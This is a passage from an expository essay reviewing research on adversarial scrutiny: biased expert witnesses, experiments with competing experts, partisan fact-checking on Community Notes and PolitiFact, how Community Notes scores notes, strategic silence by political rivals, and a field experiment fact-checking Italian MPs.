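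Later studies make the effect look less uniform. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) note in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the gap found by Murrie and colleagues was clearer on the less standardised of the two tests, which gives experts more room for interpretation. In their own experiment, 159 German psychologists and psychology students assessed the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Each believed that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them.

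Which side hired the participants made no significant difference to how credible they rated the allegation. But those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence that undermined the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. A structured method that made participants compare each piece of evidence with several hypotheses did not help. Otzipka and Volbert wanted at least 206 participants but could not find enough with the right training, so they could easily have missed a modest effect on the ratings.

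The biases of two opposing experts cancel out if they are equally large and the judge splits the difference, but a juror who hears two confident professionals contradict each other may draw another conclusion. *Expert Evidence*, an overview of research on jurors, reports that when an opposing expert criticises flawed research, jurors become more sceptical of expert evidence in general. Neither this criticism nor cross-examination seems to make them better at telling sound methods from unsound ones. In these studies, the contest failed at the judging stage, after the rival had found the error and challenged it.

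### When two experts help the person deciding

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) studied what might make judging easier. The experimenters gave 324 adults taking undergraduate classes mathematics problems from a university entrance test, each with two possible answers. Participants gained 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one. Before each problem, the experimenters picked two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who didn't. The other expert's payments were the reverse. The listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert was on their side.

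When each expert could say only "a" or "b", competition raised listeners' chance of answering correctly by an estimated 14 percentage points compared with working alone, though this was not quite statistically significant. The benefit came mainly from problems on which both experts told the truth, including the one who was paid to mislead. Listeners assumed that experts who agreed were right, which was nearly always true, since both lied about the same problem only twice. When the experts disagreed, there was no sign that hearing them helped listeners much.

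Fines for lying made experts much more honest, and small fines worked nearly as well as large ones. Compared with competition alone, a $1 fine made experts about 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth, and a $15 fine made them 44 points more likely. The money alone can't easily explain the effect of the $1 fine. With eleven listeners, the misleading expert would lose $5.50 if he told the truth and everyone believed him. If he lied about a hard problem and the listeners split roughly evenly, he would lose little more than the $1 fine. Some participants evidently disliked being fined for a lie, whatever the amount.

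Checking the experts' statements and correcting false ones did not by itself make the experts significantly more honest. But a 50% chance of being checked, with a $1 fine for anyone caught, made them about 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth. So even an uncertain threat of exposure changed what people said, as long as exposure carried a penalty.

Boudreau and McCubbins also let the experts argue. Each could give up to three reasons and respond to the other's, and listeners then read a transcript. The expert paid to mislead now lied every time, but listeners were still 44 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone.

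That average combines very different results for easy and hard problems. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) called a problem hard if fewer than half of the people working alone had solved it. They estimated how much of a possible 50 cents listeners would earn on each kind.

| What listeners heard | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 29 cents | 2 cents |
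| Two experts giving only answers | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Two experts exchanging reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Two experts giving only answers, with a $1 fine for lying | 44 cents | 36 cents |

On hard math problems, participants who read the experts' arguments did no better than those given only the experts' answers. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that most people could not follow the reasons, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying. This is worrying for AI debate, which is meant for questions the judge cannot answer alone. But the participants had only a minute to answer, and the experts were fellow students with no particular skill at explaining mathematics.

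*Competition in the Courtroom* is more optimistic about listeners who are weak at mathematics. Under competition alone, they earned 7 cents a problem and stronger listeners earned 19. When experts had to pay $1 each time they gave a reason, the two groups earned 24 and 35 cents, so the gap shrank only from 12 cents to 11. This difference was not statistically significant, and Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging reasons closes the gap. But the difference lost significance because the estimate was less precise, not because the groups' earnings had converged. The evidence that fines narrow the gap is stronger, since with a $1 fine the groups earned 28 and 32 cents.

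Fines, though, require someone who can establish that a statement was false. The experimenters could do this because they had the answers. A court has to prove perjury before punishing it, and in a dispute between experts it may be no better able than the jury to tell whether a statement was false. Penalties can therefore strengthen a contest when there is some other way for the truth to come out later, at least sometimes, but they can't replace it.

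### Competing for people who want the truth

People may be accurate because they fear a fine or because they fear losing their audience to a rival. *Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026) tested the second reason with 201 students in a game about news. A sender chose how accurate a message would be, from 50% to 100%, at a price of $2.50 for 75%, $3.60 for 80% and $10 for 100%. A computer then produced a message that was true with that probability. The receiver saw the message and its accuracy level, and decided whether to affirm it, which stood for sharing an article online. A receiver who affirmed the message gained $10 if it was true and lost $10 if it was false. The sender got $10 if the receiver affirmed it, whether or not it was true.

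A sender with no rival should choose the lowest accuracy that the receiver will accept, because anything more is wasted money. With two senders, a receiver who can affirm only one message should choose the more accurate one, so each sender has a reason to be more accurate than the other. Average accuracy was 74.3% with one sender and 81.1% with two, which fits this reasoning.

Fact-checking can give the sender a reason to spend less on accuracy. In that version of the game, each message had a 25% chance of being checked. If a checked message was false, the computer deleted it and the sender had to pay for another. The messages that get through are therefore more reliable than the sender's chosen accuracy suggests. A receiver who wants at least a 70% chance that a message is true should now accept a sender who chooses about 64% accuracy, and a sender who knows this can choose the cheaper level.

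In practice, senders chose an average accuracy of 75.4% with fact-checking, not significantly different from the 74.3% without it, and receivers became no less demanding. With both competition and fact-checking, average accuracy was 78.7%. It is unclear whether adding fact-checking weakened competition, because the paper gives two p-values for that comparison, 0.012 and 0.189.

Fact-checking still reduced the spread of falsehoods almost as much as competition did. It removed false messages but did not make senders more careful. With one sender and no checking, false messages made up 24.8% of those that receivers affirmed. Competition reduced this share to 17.6%, fact-checking to 18.5%, and the two together to 15.7%.

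The game differs greatly from real media. Its receivers knew exactly how accurate each sender was. If readers couldn't see this, an outlet would gain nothing by paying for accuracy, however many rivals it had. The receivers also earned money only for affirming the truth, and the senders did not care which message they sent. Rentschler and Samad acknowledge that people share news for other reasons and that some outlets have political aims. In the summary of an earlier version of the paper, they limit the conclusion to "unbiased media firms". They also expect fact-checking to have more effect where outlets have reputations to lose. The game left out reputation by matching players at random in every round.

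The experiment also differs from adversarial scrutiny because the senders never examined each other's messages and only tried to look like the better buy. It does support the idea that a rival's presence can make speakers more accurate without any rebuttals, provided the audience can recognise accuracy and wants it.

### Rivals who agree on the test

Scientists who disagree often behave like the partisans in the stabbing case, with each side publishing the studies and analyses that suit it. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides design a test together and agree how to run it before they see the result. Each side still wants to win, so it has a motive to look for flaws in the design, but neither can decide which evidence counts after seeing it.

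Martel, Rathje and colleagues used this approach in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* to settle a dispute about misinformation. An accuracy prompt draws people's attention to whether news is true, for instance by asking them to rate the accuracy of a single headline. Earlier studies had found that prompts improve what people share, but researchers disagreed about whether the prompts work for American Republicans and conservatives, and whether the effect depends on a person's politics.

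The two teams registered their plan in advance and combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants. They could defensibly define conservatives by party or by ideology and exclude different participants, so they ran 70 versions of the analysis instead of arguing over which was right. They also recorded which results each team regarded as critical tests. One team included the prompts that asked people to evaluate a single headline, while the other counted the whole range of analyses.

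In all 70 analyses, prompts made Republicans and conservatives better at sharing true news rather than false news. The analyses used the same data, so they are not independent confirmations, but they do rule out the possibility that the result depended on a convenient choice of method.

The teams did not settle whether prompts work better for Democrats. Single-headline prompts did work better for them, which was a critical test for one team. But the difference was significant in only half of all the analyses. Whether it was significant depended on the definition of partisanship, the rules for excluding participants and the type of prompt. Because the teams had not agreed on one decisive test, each could still interpret the results in its own way. Their disagreement was at least narrower than before, and readers could see which choices it depended on.

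This procedure avoids much of what went wrong in the other experiments. Both teams worked from the same evidence, so neither could hide a damaging study, and no lay judge had to choose between confident experts. But it needs a question that can be answered with data, and rivals who are willing to be proved wrong in public. A guilty defendant, or a politician who suspects that the data support the other side, has little reason to agree to such a test.

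## Whose errors do political rivals check?

Political rivals, unlike the teams in an adversarial collaboration, pick their own targets, and each side gains more from exposing an opponent's falsehood than an ally's. This produces asymmetric fact-checking, which is checking that falls more heavily on one side, for whatever reason. If both sides check equally hard and equally well, each should catch the errors the other ignores. But if one side checks less, or less competently, it's hard to tell from the number of errors found which side makes more of them.

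### Partisans as volunteer checkers

In January 2021 Twitter (now X) began piloting Birdwatch, which it renamed Community Notes in 2022. Selected users could flag a post as misleading and write a note explaining why, and other users rated how helpful the note was. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that users mostly challenged posts by political opponents and were more likely to rate a note as unhelpful if an opponent had written it. The notes were still accurate, as Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) point out in *The Laziness of the Crowd*.

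The same three researchers and a fourth, Gordon Pennycook, later argued in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that partisan checkers do more good than harm. They treat partisan feeling and the wish to be accurate as separate motives, so a stronger partisan need not care less about the truth. The wish to be accurate makes people more likely to flag false posts, whichever side the posts help. Partisan feeling makes them more likely to flag posts that help their opponents and less likely to flag posts that help their own side, whether or not the posts are true.

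Suppose writing a note takes enough effort that a user will flag a post only if his reasons add up to at least three points. He cares about accuracy, which gives him two points of reason to flag any false post, so without partisan feeling he flags nothing. Now suppose partisan feeling adds two points when a post helps his opponents and subtracts two when it helps his own side. False posts that help his opponents now score four, so partisanship leads him to flag them, and he still flags no true posts. If the partisan motive doubles to four points, he will also flag true posts that help them. In both cases, he leaves false posts that help his own side unflagged.

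Martel and colleagues tested the argument on 2,380 Americans, who scrolled through 80 headlines. Sixty were political, half of them false, with equal numbers favouring each party. Participants flagged the headlines they thought were false or misleading and had to explain each flag. Nearly a third flagged nothing. The more politically motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, compared with 5,305 and 61.5% for the other half. The measure of motivation included political knowledge, which could by itself help people spot falsehoods. But the researchers found similar results when they looked separately at dislike of the other party and at how extreme people's positions were.

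They also examined the first months of Birdwatch, using data from Twitter on 4,025 pilot users, about three quarters of whom never wrote a note. Two professional fact-checkers assessed 461 of the posts that users had flagged, and their verdicts agreed with 79% of the notes. The more politically extreme half of users wrote twice as many of these notes as the other half and were just as accurate. Excluding them would have removed two thirds of the correct notes without making the rest more accurate.

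The two studies differ on how readily people flag falsehoods that suit their own side. In the survey, the odds that someone flagged such a falsehood were only about a fifth lower than for one that suited the other party. On Birdwatch, 67.1% of the notes were about false posts that favoured the other party, and 11.8% were about false posts that favoured the note writer's own. Survey participants saw equal numbers of both kinds and were told to look for all of them. Birdwatch users chose what to read and what to flag, and they may have seen more of one kind than the other.

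The Birdwatch data also contain only posts that someone flagged, so we can't tell how many falsehoods nobody flagged. A falsehood that suits one side's checkers will usually be flagged only if a checker from the other side sees it. Those checkers are least likely to see claims that circulate only among supporters, like the ones in Grossman and Helpman's model.

### What a lopsided total can show

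Journalists at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, assess politicians' statements. In *Why Us and not Them*, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025) counted the articles PolitiFact published from January 2009 to January 2013, about three times as many as other American fact-checkers published. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. It rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones "half-true" or lower.

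Republicans may have said more false things, or PolitiFact may have looked for their weaker statements. The totals fit both explanations because they cover only the statements PolitiFact chose. Suppose the parties were equally dishonest, and each made 2,000 false statements in those years. A fact-checker who followed up most of the doubtful Republican claims but fewer of the doubtful Democratic ones could still find about 1,500 Republican falsehoods and 670 Democratic ones, which are roughly PolitiFact's numbers.

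Fact-checkers seem to differ more in which claims they choose than in how they judge them. In the research that Andreottola and Louis-Sidois review, American fact-checkers generally agreed when they assessed the same claim, although some studies found exceptions. But they chose largely different claims, and in several political debates they checked unequal numbers from the two sides. They also leave a great deal unchecked. Martel and colleagues describe vaccine-sceptical Facebook posts that were misleading but not plainly false. These posts contributed heavily to vaccine hesitancy, and fact-checkers did not label them. Fact-checks are also often late. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) reports that the median fact-check in the 2022 American midterm elections came out four days after the misleading story began to circulate.

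Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tried to compare the two parties without relying on professional fact-checkers. They studied 218,382 notes that Community Notes users proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. By then, X displayed a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other found it helpful. Users attached 60% of their proposed notes to posts by Republicans and 40% to posts by Democrats. Of the 19,569 notes that met X's standard for display, 70% were on posts by Republicans and 30% on posts by Democrats.

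That ratio combines two gaps of about equal size. Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic ones, and the notes on Republican posts were also 1.5 times as likely to pass (10.4% against 6.8%). A surplus of Democratic volunteers might explain the extra proposals, but it wouldn't easily explain the higher pass rate, because notes attacking accurate posts should fail when Republicans rate them too. Renault and colleagues also sampled 474,394 posts and found that Democrats still posted more on X than Republicans did, so the ratio doesn't simply reflect more Republican posts.

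This is much better evidence than PolitiFact's totals that Republicans shared more misleading posts, but it does not show how many more. A misleading post is counted only if somebody writes a good note about it. In the Birdwatch data, Republican users' notes agreed with the professional fact-checkers less often than Democratic users' notes. If Republicans were still writing weaker notes in 2023, more of the Democrats' misleading posts may have gone uncounted. For instance, only 13 of the 1,011 notes users proposed on Joe Biden's posts passed. Most of those posts may have been accurate, or the notes may have been poor.

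The people who choose which posts to check can also skew the totals against either party. X later let ordinary users request a note on a post. Research cited in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that users disproportionately requested notes on Democrats' posts, while the volunteers who write notes more often chose Republicans' posts. Someone who counted only requests might conclude that Democrats made more errors.

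### A checker who can choose whom to check

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois built a model to see which motives would produce a record like PolitiFact's. In it, two politicians, Left and Right, each try to win an election by citing a fact in their own favour. At least one of them always has a true fact to cite, and a politician without one can invent one. When both cite a fact, a fact-checker chooses one of the two claims to check and tells voters whether it is true. The fact-checker has no control over the verdict. A politician caught inventing a fact loses the election and also suffers some embarrassment.

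Suppose a neutral checker wants to catch as many falsehoods as possible. If Right's claims were more likely to be false than Left's, he would always check Right. Right would then stop inventing facts, since she would always be caught, but Left could invent them freely, so the checker would do better to switch to Left. The situation is stable only when both politicians' claims are equally likely to be false, because the checker then has no reason to concentrate on either. A neutral checker should therefore find that the same share of each side's claims is false, even if one politician lacks true facts more often.

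For example, suppose Right lacks a true fact 40% of the time, Left lacks one 30% of the time, and both have one in the remaining 30% of cases. Suppose also that the embarrassment of being caught is a tenth as bad as winning is good. In the model's stable outcome, Left always invents a fact when she has none, and Right does so three times in four. Each therefore makes a false claim in 30% of all cases, which is a third of the cases in which both cite a fact. The checker has to check Right 71% of the time to keep her from inventing facts more often. So a neutral checker can check one side much more often, but he should not find a higher share of falsehoods on that side. PolitiFact did find a higher share on one side.

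Two kinds of bias can produce that pattern. The checker may mildly prefer to catch Left, perhaps because his readers hear more of her claims. If both politicians' claims were equally likely to be false, he would check only Left, and she would stop inventing facts. The outcome is stable only when Left's claims are false less often than Right's, so the checker's record makes Left look more honest even though he is keener to catch her. Alternatively, the checker may be a partisan of Left who likes to expose Right's falsehoods and confirm Left's truths. The table applies the model's formulas to the same example.

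| What the checker wants | Share of checks on Right | Right's claims found false | Left's claims found false |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch any falsehood | 71% | 33% | 33% |
| To catch any falsehood, with Left's worth 20% more to him | 69% | 38% | 31% |
| To expose Right's falsehoods and confirm Left's truths, with a confirmed truth worth 55% as much | 69% | 38% | 31% |

A reader who saw only the published record could not tell the last two checkers apart, although they have opposite biases. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois treat Republicans as Right and Democrats as Left, and conclude that PolitiFact's record fits either a strong bias towards Democrats or a mild bias towards Republicans. The mild bias fits only if Republicans also lack true facts more often than Democrats.

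The model rules out a neutral PolitiFact only if politicians respond to fact-checking as the model assumes. A politician who makes hundreds of statements a year and sees only a few of them checked may not change what she says. A neutral checker could then find a higher share of falsehoods on one side because that side says more false things. A real fact-checker also checks many claims by each side, probably starting with the most doubtful. If he is neutral, he should stop when the next claims from the two sides are equally likely to be false, but the share of false claims among all those he has checked could still differ between the sides. So the model is better evidence that lopsided totals are hard to interpret than that PolitiFact was biased.

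It also challenges the idea that good checking must be even. When exposure does politicians little harm, voters do best if the checker gives priority to the politician who more often lacks a true fact. He checks her just often enough to stop her inventing facts, and uses his remaining checks on the other politician. In the example, this means checking Right five times in six. Right's claims would then all be true, so most checks would find no falsehoods. A checker rewarded for catching falsehoods would therefore start checking Left more often, because Left would still make false claims. When exposure does politicians more harm, several ways of dividing the checks serve voters equally well, including an even split.

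### How Community Notes requires agreement

Community Notes lets partisans choose their targets but does not let one camp decide which notes the public sees. Raters mark each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A statistical model then looks for the values that best predict all these ratings, using the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

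Here μ is an overall average. The rater's intercept, i_u, measures how generous that rater is in general, and the note's intercept, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line running from one camp to the other. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates raters' positions from who agrees with whom, without labels for who is on the left or right.

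Whether X publishes a note depends mainly on the note's intercept. Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps are at +1 and −1. Two notes each have 96 "helpful" ratings and four "not helpful" ratings.

All 96 supporters of the one-camp note belong to the +1 camp, and all four opponents belong to the −1 camp. An intercept of 0 and a factor of 0.5 predict these ratings perfectly, since 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. The two-camp note has 50 raters from each camp, and 48 in each find it helpful. Ratings don't differ by camp here, so the factor is 0 and the intercept must be 0.46 to predict the average rating of 0.96. An ordinary vote would rate the two notes equally, but the formula rates the one that both camps like much higher.

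The real model also pulls its estimates towards zero, five times as strongly for intercepts as for factors. Laprevotte calculates that this affects a note's intercept like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give it no credit. In the example, the two-camp note's score falls from 0.46 to 0.42, while the one-camp note scores about 0.03. With only 20 ratings and the same level of support, the two-camp note would score 0.32.

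Under the rules Laprevotte described in November 2026, a note must have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass several other tests. The two-camp note would clear the main threshold with 100 ratings but not with 20. X recalculates the scores every hour. It waits a short time before showing a qualifying note to the public, and the note's status can change until two weeks after it was written. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model, which allows some notes to be published with fewer ratings.

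### Which corrections the public never sees

X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most of its eventual viewers have already seen it. Many of the rest go unpublished more for lack of raters than for lack of support. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed the main model's other tests and failed only on the intercept. A third had enough support per rating that more ratings of the same kind would have qualified them. Among the older notes in that group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

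Raters may be avoiding the harder cases. Wack and colleagues studied about 2,250 posts on vaccines and asked 382 survey participants how difficult the claims would be to check. Posts that seemed harder to check were less likely to get a public note. Wack and colleagues take this as a sign that volunteers don't want to make the effort, which would leave the most plausible falsehoods uncorrected. The finding is a correlation, but their interpretation makes sense because nobody pays raters or gives them credit for difficult work.

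False claims that are easy to disprove can go uncorrected too. *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* describes a rumour that a candidate named Pratt had received no votes in one update of a Los Angeles count. The county's records disproved the rumour, and a prosecutor aligned with Donald Trump's movement publicly said it was false, but no Community Note appeared.

Requiring both camps to agree also filters out notes on the subjects that divide them most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany were less likely to reach the public than notes on other subjects. Wack and colleagues cite an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that users never saw 74% of the accurate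 notes about the 2024 American presidential election. The agreement rule stops each side from publishing unfair notes about the other, but it also lets each side's raters block some fair ones.

The camps need not be political parties. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings, allowing two lines of disagreement instead of one. One line matched left and right, while the other seemed to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most disagreement on that line. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful. But X's model allows only one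 line of disagreement, so it cannot record that a note has won agreement between left and right while dividing people over whether to trust official sources.

Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% later disappeared. After a note was displayed, the number of ratings rose by 39%. Raters who had usually agreed with its author became more favourable, and those who had usually disagreed became less so. When Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring algorithm without the later ratings from those who had usually disagreed, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose most.

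They conclude that the notes disappeared more because of polarised or strategic rating than because of poor quality. Their evidence on quality is weaker than their evidence on polarisation. They rely on earlier findings that displayed notes are generally good, but the 30% that disappeared could still be worse than the rest. Removing hostile ratings would also raise the score of a bad note. Some late opponents may have been correcting the first raters' mistakes, as adversarial scrutiny is meant to do.

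A small group of raters has a large influence on Community Notes. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about a fifth of raters had given about four fifths of 184 million ratings, and that the most active raters were more polarised than the rest. In simulations, removing even a small fraction of them substantially changed which notes the public would see. The results therefore depend on a few committed partisans, but this doesn't show that removing them would improve the results. The revised version of Martel and colleagues' paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, reports that politically motivated users also give high-quality ratings and do not make the overall results worse.

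Since July 2025, X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes, which human raters judge like any others. By May 2026 eight AI bots were writing half of all notes, according to an *Indicator* headline cited in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study covering seven months of data, found that X published 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones. Among notes with a final verdict, 88.8% of the AI-written ones succeeded, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. The bots may write better notes, or they may choose claims that are easier to check. Wack and colleagues' results suggest that choosing easier claims would also raise the success rate. AI writers could in principle cover falsehoods that partisan volunteers prefer to ignore, but raters are still scarce, and most notes, whether written by AI or by humans, never get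 enough ratings for a verdict.

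## When do rivals stay silent?

When a misleading post has no Community Note, volunteers may have missed it, or they may have seen it and left it alone. Most silences in politics are just as hard to interpret, and either side in a dispute can be the silent one. The mayor might not mention burglaries because the police figures are disappointing. If she does make her false claim, her opponent might let it pass. If he accuses her of lying, she might decline to answer.

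Any of these can be strategic silence, choosing not to disclose a fact or challenge a claim because silence is to one's advantage. Voters have reason to interpret them differently. A mayor who avoids the subject of burglaries probably has something to hide, but an opponent who doesn't challenge her claim may have found nothing wrong with it.

### Keeping an awkward fact quiet

According to the unravelling argument, a speaker who can prove a fact gains nothing by hiding it, because listeners assume the worst. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender decided whether to disclose information that a receiver lacked. The experimenters also asked players what they believed about each other, so they could tell whether senders who stayed silent were making a mistake or had correctly judged that receivers would not assume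 the worst.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld, so senders often benefited from staying silent.

Partial scepticism is not enough to cause unravelling. In the salesman example, suppose buyers assume that a silent salesman's product rates 4 out of 10, which is more sceptical than assuming it is average. Every salesman whose product rates below 4 then does better by saying nothing. These products average 2, so buyers overestimate them by two points on average.

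Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Feedback could help because a buyer who kept discovering that silence meant a 2 would lower her estimate, and salesmen with products between 2 and 4 would then start to disclose. Shoppers often get this feedback soon after a purchase, but voters get much less because a fact that a politician hides may never come out.

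### Why a rival lets a falsehood pass

A rival who has found a false claim may leave it alone for fear of spreading it. Journalists have long debated this problem. In the 2018 op-ed *The case for quarantining extremist ideas*, the media researchers danah boyd and Joan Donovan urged newsrooms to stop giving extremists a platform. They pointed to the Ku Klux Klan, which in the 1920s considered press coverage its most effective way to recruit. According to the historian Felix Harcourt, thousands of readers joined after the *New York World* ran a three-week series on the Klan in 1921. Some of them might have joined anyway. Catholic, Jewish and Black newspapers avoided giving the Klan unnecessary attention, a policy the Black press called "dignified silence".

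Some speakers may want to be challenged. In *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, boyd (2018) described accusations that Facebook and Twitter were biased against conservatives as a stunt, meant to cause outrage and pressure news and social media into reacting. If a claim is made for that purpose, a public rebuttal rewards the person who made it. The calculation about whether the mayor should lie assumed that exposure would harm her, so it fails for a speaker who mainly wants attention.

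In *Stop the Presses?*, Donovan and boyd use "strategic silence" to mean editorial discretion for the public good, as when newspapers limit their coverage of suicide. A candidate's silence, by contrast, may benefit only the candidate. Donovan and boyd also argue that newspapers no longer control what the public sees, because social media companies and their recommendation algorithms spread stories too, so they propose "strategic amplification", in which news organisations and platforms both take responsibility for what they help to spread.

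The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested whether repeating a rumour strengthens it. When President Obama proposed his health-care reform in 2009, opponents suggested that sick patients would have to go before a government "death panel" to get care. Cooperman reports in *How to Handle Rumors* that Berinsky ran an experiment on this rumour with 1,000 people in late 2010. Some read only the rumour, and others read it with a correction. He then showed some participants the rumour again and asked them to identify its source, while others answered an unrelated question. The table gives the share in each group who rejected the rumour.

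| What participants read | Did not see the rumour again | Saw the rumour again |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour only | 54% | 42% |
| Rumour and correction | 62% | 58% |

Cooperman concludes that it is dangerous to present a rumour in order to debunk it, but the figures support a narrower warning. Repetition did the most damage when nobody corrected the rumour. Participants who saw both the correction and the repetition still rejected the rumour slightly more often than those who saw neither. With about 170 people in each group, the four-point drop in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. But the benefit of the correction faded over the following month, while repetition still had an effect.

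All of these participants had seen the rumour or a correction of it. A rival must also consider people who have never heard the claim. Suppose a challenge persuades 10% of the people who had heard it to stop believing it, but leads 2% of those who had not heard it to start believing it. The challenge then reduces false belief only if more than a sixth of the audience had already heard the claim. A candidate might therefore sensibly ignore an obscure rumour, but not the one about death panels. In polls from 2009 and 2010, about 30% of Americans believed it and another 20% were unsure, so ignoring it could hardly have kept it obscure.

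Rivals also stay silent because checking claims takes time and money. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) discusses why American news organisations often leave politicians' claims unchallenged even when they could check them. Reporters want to seem objective and fear accusations of bias. Newsrooms have lost staff and have to publish faster, and political reporters focus largely on who is ahead. A local candidate does not need to look neutral, but may have even less time and money for research.

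Nyhan and Reifler's data show how seldom anyone challenges a local politician in public. They followed 1,169 state legislators in nine states through the last ten weeks of the 2012 campaign. In a database of news articles and blog posts, they found only nine legislators whose factual claims the writer or a cited source had questioned. PolitiFact gave another 18 a rating of "half true" or worse. Opponents may have made many challenges in leaflets or at meetings, but people who relied on the press would have seen hardly any.

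A rival may also stay silent because they benefit from the falsehood. If two candidates both promise tax cuts, neither wants voters to learn that the city's pension fund is nearly empty. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) cites evidence of something similar among fact-checkers. Louis-Sidois found that the six main French fact-checkers with ties to media organisations were less likely to check people and groups who shared their ideology, and more likely to agree with those they did check. Candidates have more at stake than fact-checkers, so this motive is probably at least as strong between rivals, but the French study did not test that.

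Even a rival who gains nothing from the falsehood may stay silent because he is open to the same charge. If the mayor's opponent attacks her burglary figures, she can bring up his party's exaggerated claims about hospital waiting times. If his attack would lower her support by three points and her reply would lower his by four, he does better to leave her figures alone. She may reason the same way about the hospital claims, so each lets the other's falsehood stand without having agreed to. A third candidate with a cleaner record could challenge both. It is hard to measure how common this mutual silence is, because candidates rarely explain why they avoid a subject.

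### What a listener can learn from a rival's silence

Suppose 100 out of 200 claims are false, and the rival never attacks a true one. If he finds 80 of the false claims and attacks them all, 20 false claims and 100 true ones go unchallenged. The chance that an unchallenged claim is false is then 20/120, or about 17%. The table compares this rival with one who keeps quiet about half of the false claims he finds, and with one who attacks every false claim he finds but finds few.

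| False claims the rival finds | Share of those he attacks | False claims left unchallenged, out of 100 | Chance that an unchallenged claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | All | 20 | 17% |
| 80% | Half | 60 | 37.5% |
| 20% | All | 80 | 44% |

In general, if a rival attacks a false claim with probability q, an unchallenged claim is false with probability (1 − q)/(2 − q). Here q is the chance that the rival finds the error multiplied by the chance that he then attacks it. Silence is informative only when the rival is both able and willing to speak. A listener can't tell whether a silent rival is unable or unwilling, much as investors in Dye's model can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

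As a result, she can easily be overconfident. If she thinks the rival attacks every error he finds, when he really attacks only half of them, she will put the chance that the claim is false at 17% when it is 37.5%. The press coverage of state legislators suggests that q can be very low. If only one false claim in 20 drew a challenge, silence would lower that chance from 50% to about 49%.

The rival's willingness to challenge false claims also varies by subject. He may attack 80% of the mayor's false claims about housing but none of her false claims about the pension fund, because the truth about the fund would hurt him too. An unchallenged claim about the fund is still as likely to be false as true. Voters who have watched him challenge her on housing may wrongly take his silence about the fund as a sign that her claims are true.

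The listener learns less from a rival who also attacks true claims, as partisan users sometimes did on Birdwatch. Suppose the rival attacks 80% of false claims and 40% of true ones. An unchallenged claim is then false 25% of the time, and a claim he attacks is false only 67% of the time. If he attacks true and false claims at the same rate, the listener learns nothing from his attacks or his silence.

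### What speakers do after a fact-check

A speaker who expects to be challenged can become more accurate, but can also say less or make claims that nobody can check. To find out how politicians respond, Mattozzi and colleagues worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checking organisation, and followed 55 mid-ranking Italian members of parliament (MPs) for 16 weeks in 2021.

The researchers collected the MPs' public statements from the main Italian news agencies. A computer program picked out the verifiable ones, and Pagella Politica identified which of those were incorrect. Each week for ten weeks, the researchers randomly chose one MP who had made an incorrect statement the week before and had not already been chosen, then randomly chose one of that MP's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement on Monday and tagged the MP on Twitter.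 Video advertisements aimed at the streets around parliament publicised the fact-checks to the other MPs, so both groups knew that checking was going on.

Before the fact-checks began, the ten chosen MPs made an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. After a fact-check, an MP made 0.38 fewer a week relative to the others, a drop of just over a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect lasted up to eight weeks.

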